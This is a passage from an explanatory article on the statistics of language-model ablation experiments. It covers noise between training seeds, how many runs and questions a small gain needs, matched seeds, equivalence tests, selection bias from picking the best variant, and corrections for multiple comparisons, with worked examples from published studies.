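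The last column of the table shows changes that an average can hide. On WiC, two runs gave different answers to about one question in five, but their scores typically differed by only a few points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. This matters to anyone who relies on particular answers, for example in medical diagnosis. It also matters in an ablation. A table of questions that the full-mixture model gets right and the other model gets wrong is not evidence of what the dialogues taught, because two runs of the same arm would produce a similar table.

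The Llama model's scores varied less than RoBERTa's on most tasks, though its individual answers were not consistently more stable. Bui and colleagues suggest that LoRA, which they used only for Llama, limits the noise because it trains few weights. However, comparisons within a single model suggest that LoRA can increase noise. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a model with 60 million weights to write database queries. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.8 points when all the weights were trained and 6.3 points with the smallest LoRA matrices. Alderete and colleagues also found more noise with LoRA on their main model (2.0 points against 0.4, with 15 seeds each).

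Much of that noise came from the learning rate. Alderete and colleagues cut both learning rates to a quarter, and these lower values did best on separate validation data. LoRA's standard deviation fell from 2.0 to 0.65 points, compared with 0.6 for training all the weights. An unsuitable learning rate can therefore make an arm's results noisier as well as worse.

Noise can also be small in larger models. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) repeated some of its runs three times on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights. A control arm that trained on random numbers instead of text had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A team can't safely use a noise level from another paper or, as the *Tulu 3* seeds showed, even from another size of the same model.

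### The labelling study and the two-standard-deviation rule

The least variation in scores between runs comes from Khan and Misri (2026), *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, a study of how much training data a small model needs. The model, Laya, reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test items. Three of the four training runs on all the data scored 86.9% and the other scored 86.8%, but pairs of runs picked different options on an average of 9.5% of the test items.

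Part of this agreement is probably luck. Across the four runs, the standard deviations on the test's seven tasks ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 points. If the tasks had varied independently, the overall score would have had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, ten times what Khan and Misri observed. Gains on some tasks happened to cancel losses on others, and a fifth run could easily fall outside the range of these four.

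Scores varied more with less data. Two runs on 20% of the examples scored 78.7% and 80.9% (a standard deviation of 1.6 points), and two runs on half of the examples scored 85.4% and 84.3% (0.7 points). Noise may well grow as the data shrinks, but two runs per size are weak evidence for this, and the runs on smaller subsets also had fewer training steps.

Khan and Misri's apparent gain from longer training was smaller than the difference between two seeds. Training on the 20% subset for 20 epochs instead of four raised the score from 78.7% to 80.6%, but a second four-epoch run with a different seed scored 80.9%.

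Khan and Misri judge whether more data helped by comparing the score gain from each increase in data size with twice the standard deviation at the smaller size. Going from 20% to 35% of the data raised the score by 2.9 points, which is less than 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, so they class the gain as within seed noise. Going from 50% to 75% raised it by 2.2 points, which is more than 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so that gain passes their test.

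The rule is unreliable with two seeds. The standard deviation of two scores is their difference divided by √2, so two runs that happen to score close together make the noise look tiny. For the 50% subset, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.3 to 23 points.

If all runs have the same true standard deviation σ, the rule would pass a step with no real effect about 35% of the time. Each step compares the mean of two runs with a single run at the next size, so the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(1/2 + 1), or 1.22σ. It would exceed 2σ by chance only about 10% of the time if σ were known exactly, but the rule uses an estimate from two runs. To hold false alarms at 5%, the step would have to be 15.6 times the estimated standard deviation, or about 11 points for the 50% subset. A t-test, which accounts for the poor estimate, gives p-values of 0.38 for the step that failed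 the rule and 0.25 for the one that passed, so this evidence doesn't distinguish either step from training noise. The overall rise from about 80% to 87% is much clearer because it appears across many runs.

### Which variation belongs in the error bar

Researchers disagree about what an error bar should cover. The Greek team argues that it should cover the spread over training runs. Sida Wang calls this an intuitive standard but not the statistical one, because the retrained models all answer the same questions, so their spread leaves out the noise from sampling those questions.

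Wang tested whether one kind of noise can be used to estimate the other by comparing pairs of models that differed only in training seed. If each question on which two models disagree were equally likely to favor either model, independently of the others, about 5% of pairs should show a difference with p < 0.05. The share was higher on NQ, a test of factual questions, and lower on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

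Both results are possible because a training seed affects the answers to all the questions at once, whereas sampling varies each answer separately. Suppose two runs disagree on 60 of 500 questions. If the disagreements are independent, the scores will typically differ by about √60, or roughly eight questions. The gap can be much larger if one run develops a habit that makes many answers wrong, as the low Greek run did. A habit can also make the gap smaller. If a model starts answering "yes" more often, it gets some questions right that it used to miss and others wrong that it used to get right, and on a balanced test these changes nearly cancel. The four Laya runs resemble this case because they disagreed on many questions but had almost equal scores.

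To make a claim about how the recipe performs on new questions, the team with the dialogues needs to account for both kinds of noise. Suppose runs of each arm have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, as in the three full-mixture runs that scored 71%, 72% and 73%. The gap between two single runs then has a standard error of 1.4 points from training noise. The questions and sampled answers contribute 1.55 points, so the combined standard error is √(1.4² + 1.55²), or 2.1 points. This is somewhat too high, because a question whose answer flips from run to run contributes to both figures. The gain of 1.6 points is smaller than this combined error.

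Bethard objects that varying only the seed is also too narrow, because the seed is one training setting among many, like the learning rate or batch size. Researchers who want to compare the best models that two methods can produce should tune the seed along with the other settings, since most seeds don't produce the best model. Those who want to compare the methods in general should vary all the settings, because changing only the seed samples "a small biased slice" of the models each method can produce.

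Alderete and colleagues' results support the second point. At their original learning rates, training all the weights beat LoRA by 2.06 points, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95 across 15 seeds per arm. At the tuned rates, LoRA was ahead by 0.37 points. The interval was accurate for the original rates, but running more seeds at those rates could not have shown that the result depended on the learning rates.

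Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend varying as much as possible between runs, because averaging reduces only the variance from things that change. Suppose the data order and the choice of training examples each contribute a variance of 1 to the score. If ten runs vary only the order, their average has a variance of 1/10 + 1 = 1.1, because all ten use the same examples. Varying both reduces it to 2/10 = 0.2. The full version of this approach repeats the search for good settings before every run, which takes more computing than most teams have. Bouthillier and colleagues found that searching once and then varying everything else came close to the full version with about a fiftieth of the computing.

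A team deciding whether to keep the dialogues in its own recipe can still fix the settings and vary only the seed. Authors making a general claim about synthetic dialogues need to vary the settings too and state the range they consider reasonable. A wider range makes the claim more general but adds noise, so supporting the claim takes more runs.

### Using the same seeds in both arms

The team could train both arms with seeds 1, 2 and 3, and compare the two models for each seed. As with comparing two models on the same questions, the effect on the standard error depends on a correlation, here the correlation ρ between the arms' scores across seeds. When the arms are equally noisy, matching the seeds multiplies the standard error of the difference between them by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, zero leaves it unchanged, and −0.4 makes it 18% larger.

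Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy where a learning program sets taxes, and measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 between same-seed runs with and without a basic income. With 22 seeds, the interval for the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma paired the runs by seed, and −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma ignored the pairing. Sharma suggests that each seed steers the program toward one of a few tax regimes, whether or not a basic income is available. Fine-tuning a language model may have no comparable effect.

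The database-query study offers some evidence from language models. These are its accuracies, in percent, for LoRA with two sizes of added matrices (the rank sets the size):

| Seed | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 38.6 | 45.8 | 7.2 |
| 123 | 27.8 | 38.6 | 10.8 |
| 456 | 27.6 | 38.8 | 11.2 |

The average difference is 9.7 points. Treating the six runs as independent gives a 95% interval from −2.3 to 21.8, while analysing the three differences between runs with the same seed gives 4.3 to 15.2. Seed 42 gave the highest score in both arms of this comparison, at ranks 8 and 16, and when the team trained all the weights. If the seed had no shared effect across these five arms, one seed would come first in all of them about 1 time in 81. The seed-42 runs may have shared something else, such as being the runs on which the team chose its settings. Zhou, Savova and Wang found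 no seed that was consistently better across their tasks, so seed 42 isn't better in general.

In a data ablation, using the same seed gives both arms the same starting weights, but shuffling 40,000 examples and shuffling 32,000 produces unrelated orders. The team can match the arms more closely by shuffling the full mixture once for each seed and then deleting the dialogues from the shuffled list. The remaining examples keep their relative order, although they still fall into different batches.

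Matching also makes the noise estimate less precise. With three seeds per arm, the estimate comes from three differences instead of six separate scores, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side instead of 2.8. The matched interval is then typically narrower only if the correlation between matched scores is above about 0.58. That threshold falls to 0.31 with five seeds per arm and 0.09 with 15.

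To check whether matching helped, the team can compare the standard deviation of the differences with the value expected from unrelated runs, √(σ_A² + σ_B²), where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two arms. For the two LoRA arms, the differences have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with an expected 7.5. This check is only a rough guide with so few seeds, because even when the true correlation is zero, three pairs of runs give a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, half the time. The team should therefore choose between the matched and unmatched analysis before it sees the scores, ideally based on earlier runs of similar arms. Choosing whichever interval is narrower would produce too many false alarms.

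## How many runs and questions a small gain needs

The team with the synthetic dialogues measured a 1.6-point gap with one run per arm, and its scores vary by about 1.0 point between runs. Before training more models, it can calculate how many runs it would need.

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a true effect of a given size, where "detects" usually means a p-value below 0.05. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gain that the experiment would detect with a chosen power, conventionally 80%. At 80% power, the experiment misses a gain of that size one time in five.

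Before 2020, language researchers rarely calculated statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a real gain. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that on MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The average improvement that papers claimed on MRPC was 0.63 points, too small for the test to detect reliably.

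### The formula for two arms

Suppose the team trains each arm n times and the scores in each arm have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A gain is significant under the test if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true gain is Δ, the gains from repeated experiments form a bell curve centred on Δ. For 80% of the curve to lie above the threshold, its centre has to be 0.84 standard errors higher than the threshold. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

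Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2 × (2.80 σ/Δ)² = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

With σ = 1.0 and Δ = 1.6, n is 6.1, so each arm needs seven seeds, for 14 runs in total. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, detecting a gain half as large, 0.8 points, takes about four times as many runs, or 25 per arm. With a single run per arm, the chance of detecting a true gain of 1.6 points is about 20%, even if the team already knows σ.

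When there are only a few runs, a team needs slightly more than the formula gives, because it has to estimate σ from the same scores. The t-test allows for this with a higher threshold. With seven runs per arm, the threshold is 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96, which lowers the power from 85% to about 78%. An eighth run per arm raises the power to about 84%. With three runs per arm, the threshold is 2.78 and the power is about a third.

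For runs with matched seeds in the two arms, Krishnamachari gives the corresponding formula n = (2.80 s/Δ)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences between matched runs. When matching has no effect, s is 1.41σ and the two formulas give the same n.

Scores that don't follow a bell curve require a simulation. Card and colleagues recommend generating many imaginary experiments with a known effect, running the planned test on each, and counting how often the result is significant. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between its training method and four others with five seeds, and used this kind of simulation to examine the test. The simulation drew results at random from the observed seeds, made the other method's errors 1.5 times as large, and repeated this 4,000 times. The test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with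 ten and 84% with 15. When the team then ran 15 seeds, the difference was significant against every other method (p < 0.002). It would remain significant if those p-values were doubled to account for testing twice.

### Adding the noise from the questions

The same reasoning gives the number of questions for a comparison between two particular models. In Miller's formula, the number is

N = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

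where 7.85 is 2.80², δ is the gain as a fraction, ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' chances of success, σ_A² and σ_B² are the answer variances, and K is the number of answers per question. With one answer per question, the three variances in the running example add up to about 0.12. Detecting a gain of 0.016 would then take about 3,700 questions instead of 500. Miller's own example, a three-point gain with no answer noise and ω² = 1/9, needs 969.

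For a claim about the recipe on new questions, the training noise comes on top, as in the earlier calculation for single runs. Suppose the team averages over enough runs and answers that the only remaining question noise comes from the dialogues helping more on some questions than on others. Call its contribution to the standard error q. The standard error of the gain is then

√(2σ²/n + q²)

If q is 1.0 point and the team trains seven seeds per arm, the standard error is √(2/7 + 1), or 1.13 points. More seeds shrink only the first term. This table gives the minimum detectable effect in points, treating σ = 1.0 as known:

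| Seeds per arm | For these 500 questions | For new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 |

Seven seeds are about enough to show that the recipe with the dialogues is better on this benchmark. They give only a 29% chance of showing that a true gain of 1.6 points extends to other questions of the same kind, and unlimited seeds would raise that to just 36%. The team could reach an 80% chance with 14 seeds per arm and about 2,700 questions. With seven seeds, it would need more than 12,000 questions, because training noise would account for almost all of the error that an 80% chance allows.

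*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* illustrates the second row of the table. Its chrF++ scores had standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds, so with three seeds per model it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.4 to 2.2 points. Allowing for the small sample raises that threshold somewhat. Unsurprisingly, its intervals across seeds showed no clear difference in chrF++.

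### What the Greek team would have needed

After three seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calculated how many runs its comparisons should have had. It used 90% power instead of 80%, which changes 0.84 in the formula to 1.28 and adds about a third to the number of runs. Its largest gap between two recipes, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds per arm, and a gap of 3.2 points would have needed about 40. The project did not have the resources for either. At 80% power the numbers are about 8 and 30.

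Even these figures are rough, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three seeds per arm would be enough to detect the 6.3-point gap at the lower end, but about 400 would be needed at the upper end. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of around ten seeds to estimate the noise. Ten seeds give a much narrower interval than three, but the largest plausible sample size is still about seven times the smallest. A team can allow for this by calculating the number of runs for several plausible standard deviations instead of only its best estimate.

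### Testing one effect across 15 trained models

The Greek team found one consistent effect on accuracy. Its six reasoning-only models scored an average of 6.9 points higher than its nine models with a second training phase. The team found this by pooling runs it had already made for other purposes. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between averages of six and nine runs has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 points for the difference between two single runs.

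In the team's permutation test, there are 5,005 ways to choose which six of the 15 scores belong to the reasoning-only models. The p-value of 0.0008 means that only about four of those choices give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

The calculation assumes the scores are exchangeable, meaning that if the second phase had no effect, every way of assigning them to the two groups would be equally likely. That would be false if the reasoning-only models tended to be trained on better versions of the data. The runs came from the project's history, and nobody had balanced the data versions between the groups.

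Shuffling scores only within each data version removes this problem, but only three versions had models in both groups, which left just 16 possible arrangements. The real arrangement ranked second, giving a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. Even ranking first would have given 1/16, or 0.0625. Because this test could never have produced p < 0.05, its failure to do so is not evidence against the effect.

If the data versions are reasonably balanced, pooling different arms also gives a result that applies to several versions of the data, while repeating one arm covers only one. The result does not extend to other models. On OpenAI's model, the version with the second phase scored 5.6 points higher, with one run of each. To settle the question for Qwen, the team proposes a new experiment that balances the data versions, for example by training every version with both recipes.

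### Why weak experiments exaggerate

Low power makes significant results misleading as well as rare. Suppose the dialogues really add 0.5 points and the team trains each arm once, so training noise gives the gap a standard error of 1.41 points. To be significant, the gap has to exceed 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.8 points, so any significant gap is more than five times the true gain.

Only about 6% of such experiments would give a significant result. These significant results would average 3.3 points in size, nearly seven times the true gain, and about one in six would wrongly make the dialogues look harmful. With seven seeds per arm and a true gain of 1.6 points, the significant results would be only about 9% too large on average.

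Card and colleagues, borrowing terms from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, call these Type-M errors (of magnitude) and Type-S errors (of sign). They work through a case close to the running example, with a 500-question test, a true gain of two points and two models that agree on 90% of the questions. The power is about 25%, and a significant gain is on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 questions, the power rises to nearly 80%, and a significant gain is on average only 1.1 times the true one. These figures are for two fixed models and leave out training noise, which Card and colleagues omitted because papers reported too little about it.

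A surprisingly large gain from a small experiment will probably be smaller when the experiment is repeated, even if the authors ran only one comparison and reported it honestly. Picking the best of several results biases the reported gain further upward.

Teams sometimes calculate power after the experiment by treating the observed gain as the true one. Card and colleagues advise against this because the result only restates the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an "observed power" of about 50%. A power calculation is useful when the assumed gain comes from outside the experiment, such as from earlier work or from the smallest gain that would make the data component worth adding.

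### Showing that a component does not matter

Authors also conclude from ablation tables that a component is useless because removing it caused no significant drop. With one run per arm, removing even a component worth 1.6 points will probably cause no significant drop. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe nearly making this mistake in *Phantom Gains*. They were counting the problems that a model gained or lost when it trained on its own answers, and from a pilot with 112 problems they would have reported that two training methods did not differ. These counts had about a tenth of the power of overall accuracy, so the pilot was far too small to show whether the methods differed.

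No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, but a team can show that the difference is too small to matter if it has decided how large a difference would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, calls this threshold the smallest effect size of interest. If producing the dialogues is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 1 point, the team can set bounds of −1 and +1 and test whether the true difference lies between them.

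*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a difference above the upper bound, and the other a difference below the lower bound. If both give p < 0.05, the team can treat the arms as practically equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

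Suppose removing the dialogues lowers the score by an average of 0.4 points, and each arm has a standard deviation of 1.0 point:

| Seeds per arm | 90% interval for the drop | 95% interval for the drop | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.6 to 1.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | Not enough evidence either way |
| 18 | −0.2 to 1.0 | −0.3 to 1.1 | Less than 1 point, and possibly zero |
| 60 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.8 | Real, but less than 1 point |

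Before rounding, the upper end of the 90% interval for 18 seeds is 0.96, and the lower end of the 95% interval for 60 seeds is 0.04. An ordinary significance test finds no significant drop in either of the first two rows, although they support different decisions. Krishnamachari recommends a stricter rule, under which the whole 95% interval must lie inside the bounds, and the second row would fail it.

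Showing that a component is useless can take more runs than showing that it helps. If the dialogues truly have no effect, the team needs 18 seeds per arm for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 1 point, compared with 16 to detect a 1-point gain. If the team only wants to know whether it can safely drop the dialogues, a rise in the score doesn't matter, so it can test only whether the loss is less than 1 point. This non-inferiority test takes 13 seeds per arm. These numbers treat σ as known, so a real experiment needs slightly more seeds.

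The team must choose the equivalence bounds before it sees the results, since wide enough bounds make almost any result equivalent to zero. Reporting the interval also lets readers apply their own bounds. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) does this for a tighter constraint on the weights, which raised the loss with some seeds and lowered it with others. The study uses its intervals to rule out an improvement in the loss of more than 0.0049 at the smallest of three training budgets and more than 0.0003 at the largest, rather than saying that the constraint had no effect.

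### What repetition costs

The main objection to all this is the compute it requires. At 192 processor-hours per run, 14 runs of the smaller *Tulu 3* model would take about 2,700 processor-hours, and 14 runs of the larger one about 45,000. The orthogonality study notes that papers comparing pretraining methods on models with one to eight billion weights commonly train each arm once.

The objection is much weaker for small fine-tuning runs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) used five seeds in every condition. Its roughly 1,094 runs, including generating data and testing the models, took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards. They averaged under half an hour each, so 14 such runs would take less than seven hours. Of the seven controls whose costs Xu and colleagues list in their study, training at least three seeds was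 the most expensive, at $282. The extra seeds mattered because, for a single method, the number of problems lost for each problem gained ranged from 0.55 (a net gain) to 1.53 (a net loss) depending on the seed.

When a team can do only a few runs, it can often use them better by testing fewer components. A table with a full mixture and five ablations takes six runs. If σ is 1.0 point, comparing one ablation with the full mixture can reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. With three seeds for the full mixture and three for the arm without the dialogues, the same formula gives 2.3 points, but the team would learn nothing about the other four components.

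#### Repeating only the baseline

An option that takes less compute is to repeat one arm, usually the full mixture, and use the spread of its results to judge single runs of the others. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained one configuration of a very small language model with five seeds and got a mean perplexity of 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046. It proposes that standard deviation as a noise level for comparisons between single runs.

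With m runs of the baseline and one of the other arm, the standard error of the difference is σ√(1 + 1/m). Five baseline runs reduce it to 1.10σ, from 1.41σ with one, but more runs can't bring it below σ. The t-test threshold for a standard deviation estimated from five runs is 2.78, so a new run has to differ from the baseline average by about three standard deviations, here 0.14 in perplexity, to be significant. This assumes that the other arm is equally noisy. The real noise could also be larger, because the five seeds changed only the starting weights and not the order of the data.

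Repeating the baseline also reduces an error shared by every row of an ablation table, since each ablation is compared with the same baseline. If the only full-mixture run happens to score 2 points above its recipe's average, every component appears to contribute 2 points more than it does. If the team can repeat all the arms, the most efficient plan for k ablations gives the baseline about √k times as many runs as each ablation. With five ablations, that could mean nine runs of the full mixture and four of each ablation.

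A larger set of baseline runs can show how often a single run is misleading. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran unchanged training code 693 times. The study estimated that researchers who tested each proposed improvement with one seed, and accepted it if it saved at least 64 training steps, would accept about one in seven useless changes.

#### Spending the runs on the main claim

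A team can also repeat only the comparison that its main conclusion depends on. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) added two seeds to each arm of its central comparison, for three per arm. All three models trained with the new method beat all three others. The ranking alone is limited evidence, because two equivalent methods would separate completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. The sizes of the differences are more convincing. The arms were 0.042 to 0.050 apart in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, while the original seed differed from the average of the new ones by at most 0.0015. The orthogonality study similarly used three seeds for nearly all its main results and mostly one for its searches over training settings.

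#### Using every run in several comparisons

*Who Moved the Frontier?* trained every combination of three changes to a training recipe, with at least three seeds for each. Three seeds for each of the eight combinations makes 24 runs, 12 with any given change and 12 without it. If the changes don't interact, the estimated effect of each has a standard error of σ√(2/12), or 0.41σ, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. That is half the standard error of a comparison between three runs and three. The study also estimated a single standard deviation from all the combinations together, which is much more precise than an estimate from three seeds. One change improved the score by about nine times that standard deviation and another by about three times, and no interaction was distinguishable from zero. When data components do interact, as in the overlapping sources described earlier,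 the average effect is precise but may not describe any mixture the team wants to use.

#### Stopping early

The team doesn't have to fix the number of runs in advance. It could train a few seeds, test the result, and train more only if the result is unclear. But it can't keep adding seeds and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the dialogues had no effect, testing at five equally spaced points would produce a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of 5%, and unlimited testing would almost certainly produce one.

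A sequential test fixes in advance when the team will check the results, and makes each test stricter. The simplest version divides the 5% significance level equally between the tests. The team could plan to test after four seeds per arm and again after eight, requiring p < 0.025 each time. If the true gain is 1.6 points and σ is known to be 1.0, it would stop at the first test about half the time. The plan would take about 12 runs on average, compared with 14 for the fixed design, and both would have about 85% power. With a larger gain, the team would save more runs because it would usually stop at the first test. If there were no gain, it would nearly always need all 16 runs, unless it had also planned to stop when the first four seeds per arm made a worthwhile gain unlikely.

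## How picking the best of many variants inflates a gain

Suppose the team had written ten versions of its synthetic dialogues, trained one model on each, and reported only the best score. If all ten versions are equally good and every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the best score will on average be 1.54 points above their common mean. That is nearly the whole 1.6-point gain in the running example. Statisticians call this overstatement selection bias or the winner's curse.

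The probability that a single score is less than one standard deviation above the mean is 0.841. The best of ten scores is below that level only if all ten are, and the probability of that is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%. Repeating this calculation for every level gives the average of the best score, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.16 for five, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. Training each of the ten variants three times would reduce the noise in each variant's average to 0.58 points and the bias to 0.9 points.

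Usually some variants really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true values of the variants have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, the best-looking variant leads the average one by

κ × √(s² + e²)

where κ is 1.54 for ten variants. Only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. With noise of 1.0 point, the results in points are:

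| True spread of the ten variants | Measured lead of the best | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| 1.0 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2.0 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 0.69 |

### Components, checkpoints, seeds and benchmarks

A team can introduce this bias without noticing, most obviously by trying many data components and writing a paper about the one that worked. Readers see only that comparison and can't know about the others.

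Choosing a checkpoint on the test set has a similar effect. A training run saves copies of the model at intervals, and the team reports the copy with the highest test score. Copies from one run share much of their noise, which makes the bias smaller. If their noise has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.75 give a bias of 0.77 points instead of 1.54. When both arms choose among the same number of checkpoints, the biases roughly cancel in the gap, although both scores are too high. They don't cancel if the rival's score comes from its last checkpoint or from another paper. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation questions avoids the problem.

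Reporting only the best seed inflates a recipe's score in the same way. The three runs of the Greek reasoning model averaged 73.8 and the best scored 76.4, so reporting only that run would have added 2.6 points. The best run may be a better model than the other two, in which case anyone who downloads it will benefit. But someone who trains a new model with the same recipe should expect the average.

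Picking the highest single run also favours noisy recipes. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, better training data cut the average standard deviation across seeds from 2.47 to 0.82 points on one set of benchmarks. If ten recipes were equally good, but nine had the smaller standard deviation and one had the larger, the noisy recipe would get the best score about three times in ten.

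Authors can also pick the best result after training, when they decide which benchmark to highlight. If a component has no effect and the team tests it on eight independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one shows a difference with p < 0.05 is 34%. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), which compares recipes for dividing training data among logic problems, shows how misleading single cells can be. In 131 of 396 cells, training appeared to make the model worse at a type of reasoning outside the recipe. With only 40 questions per cell, none of these results was significant after correction for the number of tests. The study then pooled the cells for each recipe and found a clear loss for six recipes, no clear change for four, and a clear gain for none.

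### A thousand experiments in stages

OpenThoughts, a project to build open training data for reasoning models, chose its recipe through a series of comparisons, picking the winner of each. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe more than 1,000 experiments in *Open Thoughts*. For each variant, they prepared 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding and science.

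They first compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions, then tested how many of the best sources to mix. Next they tested, in order, filters for the questions, the removal of duplicates together with the number of answers per question, filters for the answers, and the choice of teacher, the model that writes the answers. At each stage they generally kept the option with the highest average score. They set aside four other benchmarks until the end.

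Each score in the tables has a standard error, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 points, calculated by testing one trained model repeatedly. Guha and colleagues ran the small mathematics competitions ten times, one coding benchmark six times and four other benchmarks three times, but ran the 500-question MATH500 only once, so the standard errors cover answer-sampling noise on seven of the eight benchmarks. They leave out noise from retraining, having the teacher write new answers, and the choice of test questions. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that scores fluctuate even with a fixed dataset.

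The tables themselves allow a rough estimate of the missing noise, because the winner of one stage seems to reappear as an ordinary arm in the next. For example, the best filter for coding questions scored 43.0. The next stage has an arm with one answer per question and no removal of duplicates, which should be the same recipe, and it scored 39.8. Guha and colleagues do not say that the recipes are identical, but there are nine such pairs:

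| Winner, and its apparent repeat in the next stage | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source, then the "top 1" mixture | 38.8 → 39.9 | 38.1 → 37.6 | 34.3 → 33.6 |
| Best mixture, then randomly chosen questions | 41.3 → 39.7 | 37.6 → 35.2 | 33.7 → 33.8 |
| Best question filter, then one answer and no deduplication | 43.0 → 39.8 | 41.9 → 38.3 | 35.9 → 35.5 |

Seven of the nine scores fell, and the average change was −1.2 points, as expected from selection bias. The spread of the changes suggests that each score has noise of about 1.1 points, more than twice the typical reported standard error.

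Several choices are still well supported despite noise of that size. The best and worst coding sources were 17.2 points apart. Mixing 16 sources gave the lowest average of the five mixtures in all three subjects, which would happen by chance 1 time in 125. QwQ-32B was the best teacher model in all three subjects. The size of its lead over DeepSeek-R1 for code is less certain, because the main text gives DeepSeek-R1's score as 42.3 and the appendix gives it as 38.0.

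The order of the top three coding sources, which scored 38.8, 38.4 and 37.7, could easily be due to chance. The best question filters beat a random choice of questions by 3.3 points for code and 6.7 for mathematics. Filtering probably did help, but by less than that. The variants in the next stage all used the filtered questions, and on average they beat the random choice by only 1.2 points for code and 3.2 for mathematics, although they also differed in the number of answers and the removal of duplicates.

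### Correcting a ten-row table

The table of answer filters for code has ten rows. The natural baseline is the random filter, which keeps the same number of examples as the others and scored 39.8. Comparing the other nine rows with it requires nine tests, each with a chance of a false positive.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. For nine independent tests at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The rows of an ablation table share a baseline, so their errors are correlated, which lowers the rate to about 27% if the baseline and all the variants are equally noisy. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found a similar reduction, from 26.5% for independent tests to 19.2%, when it simulated all six comparisons among four equally good models.

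The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, brought the simulated rate down to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but can accept more results. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/9, the next with 0.05 × 2/9, and so on, then accepts everything up to the last one that passes.

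These are the nine comparisons, with p-values calculated from the printed standard errors:

| Answer filter | Score | Difference from random | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove long paragraphs | 30.3 | −9.5 | < 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| FastText classifier | 42.3 | 2.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.011 |
| No filter (twice the data) | 42.2 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0071 | 0.017 |
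| Keep shortest answers | 42.0 | 2.2 | 0.0006 | 0.0083 | 0.022 |
| Require Python code | 41.7 | 1.9 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Majority agreement | 41.3 | 1.5 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
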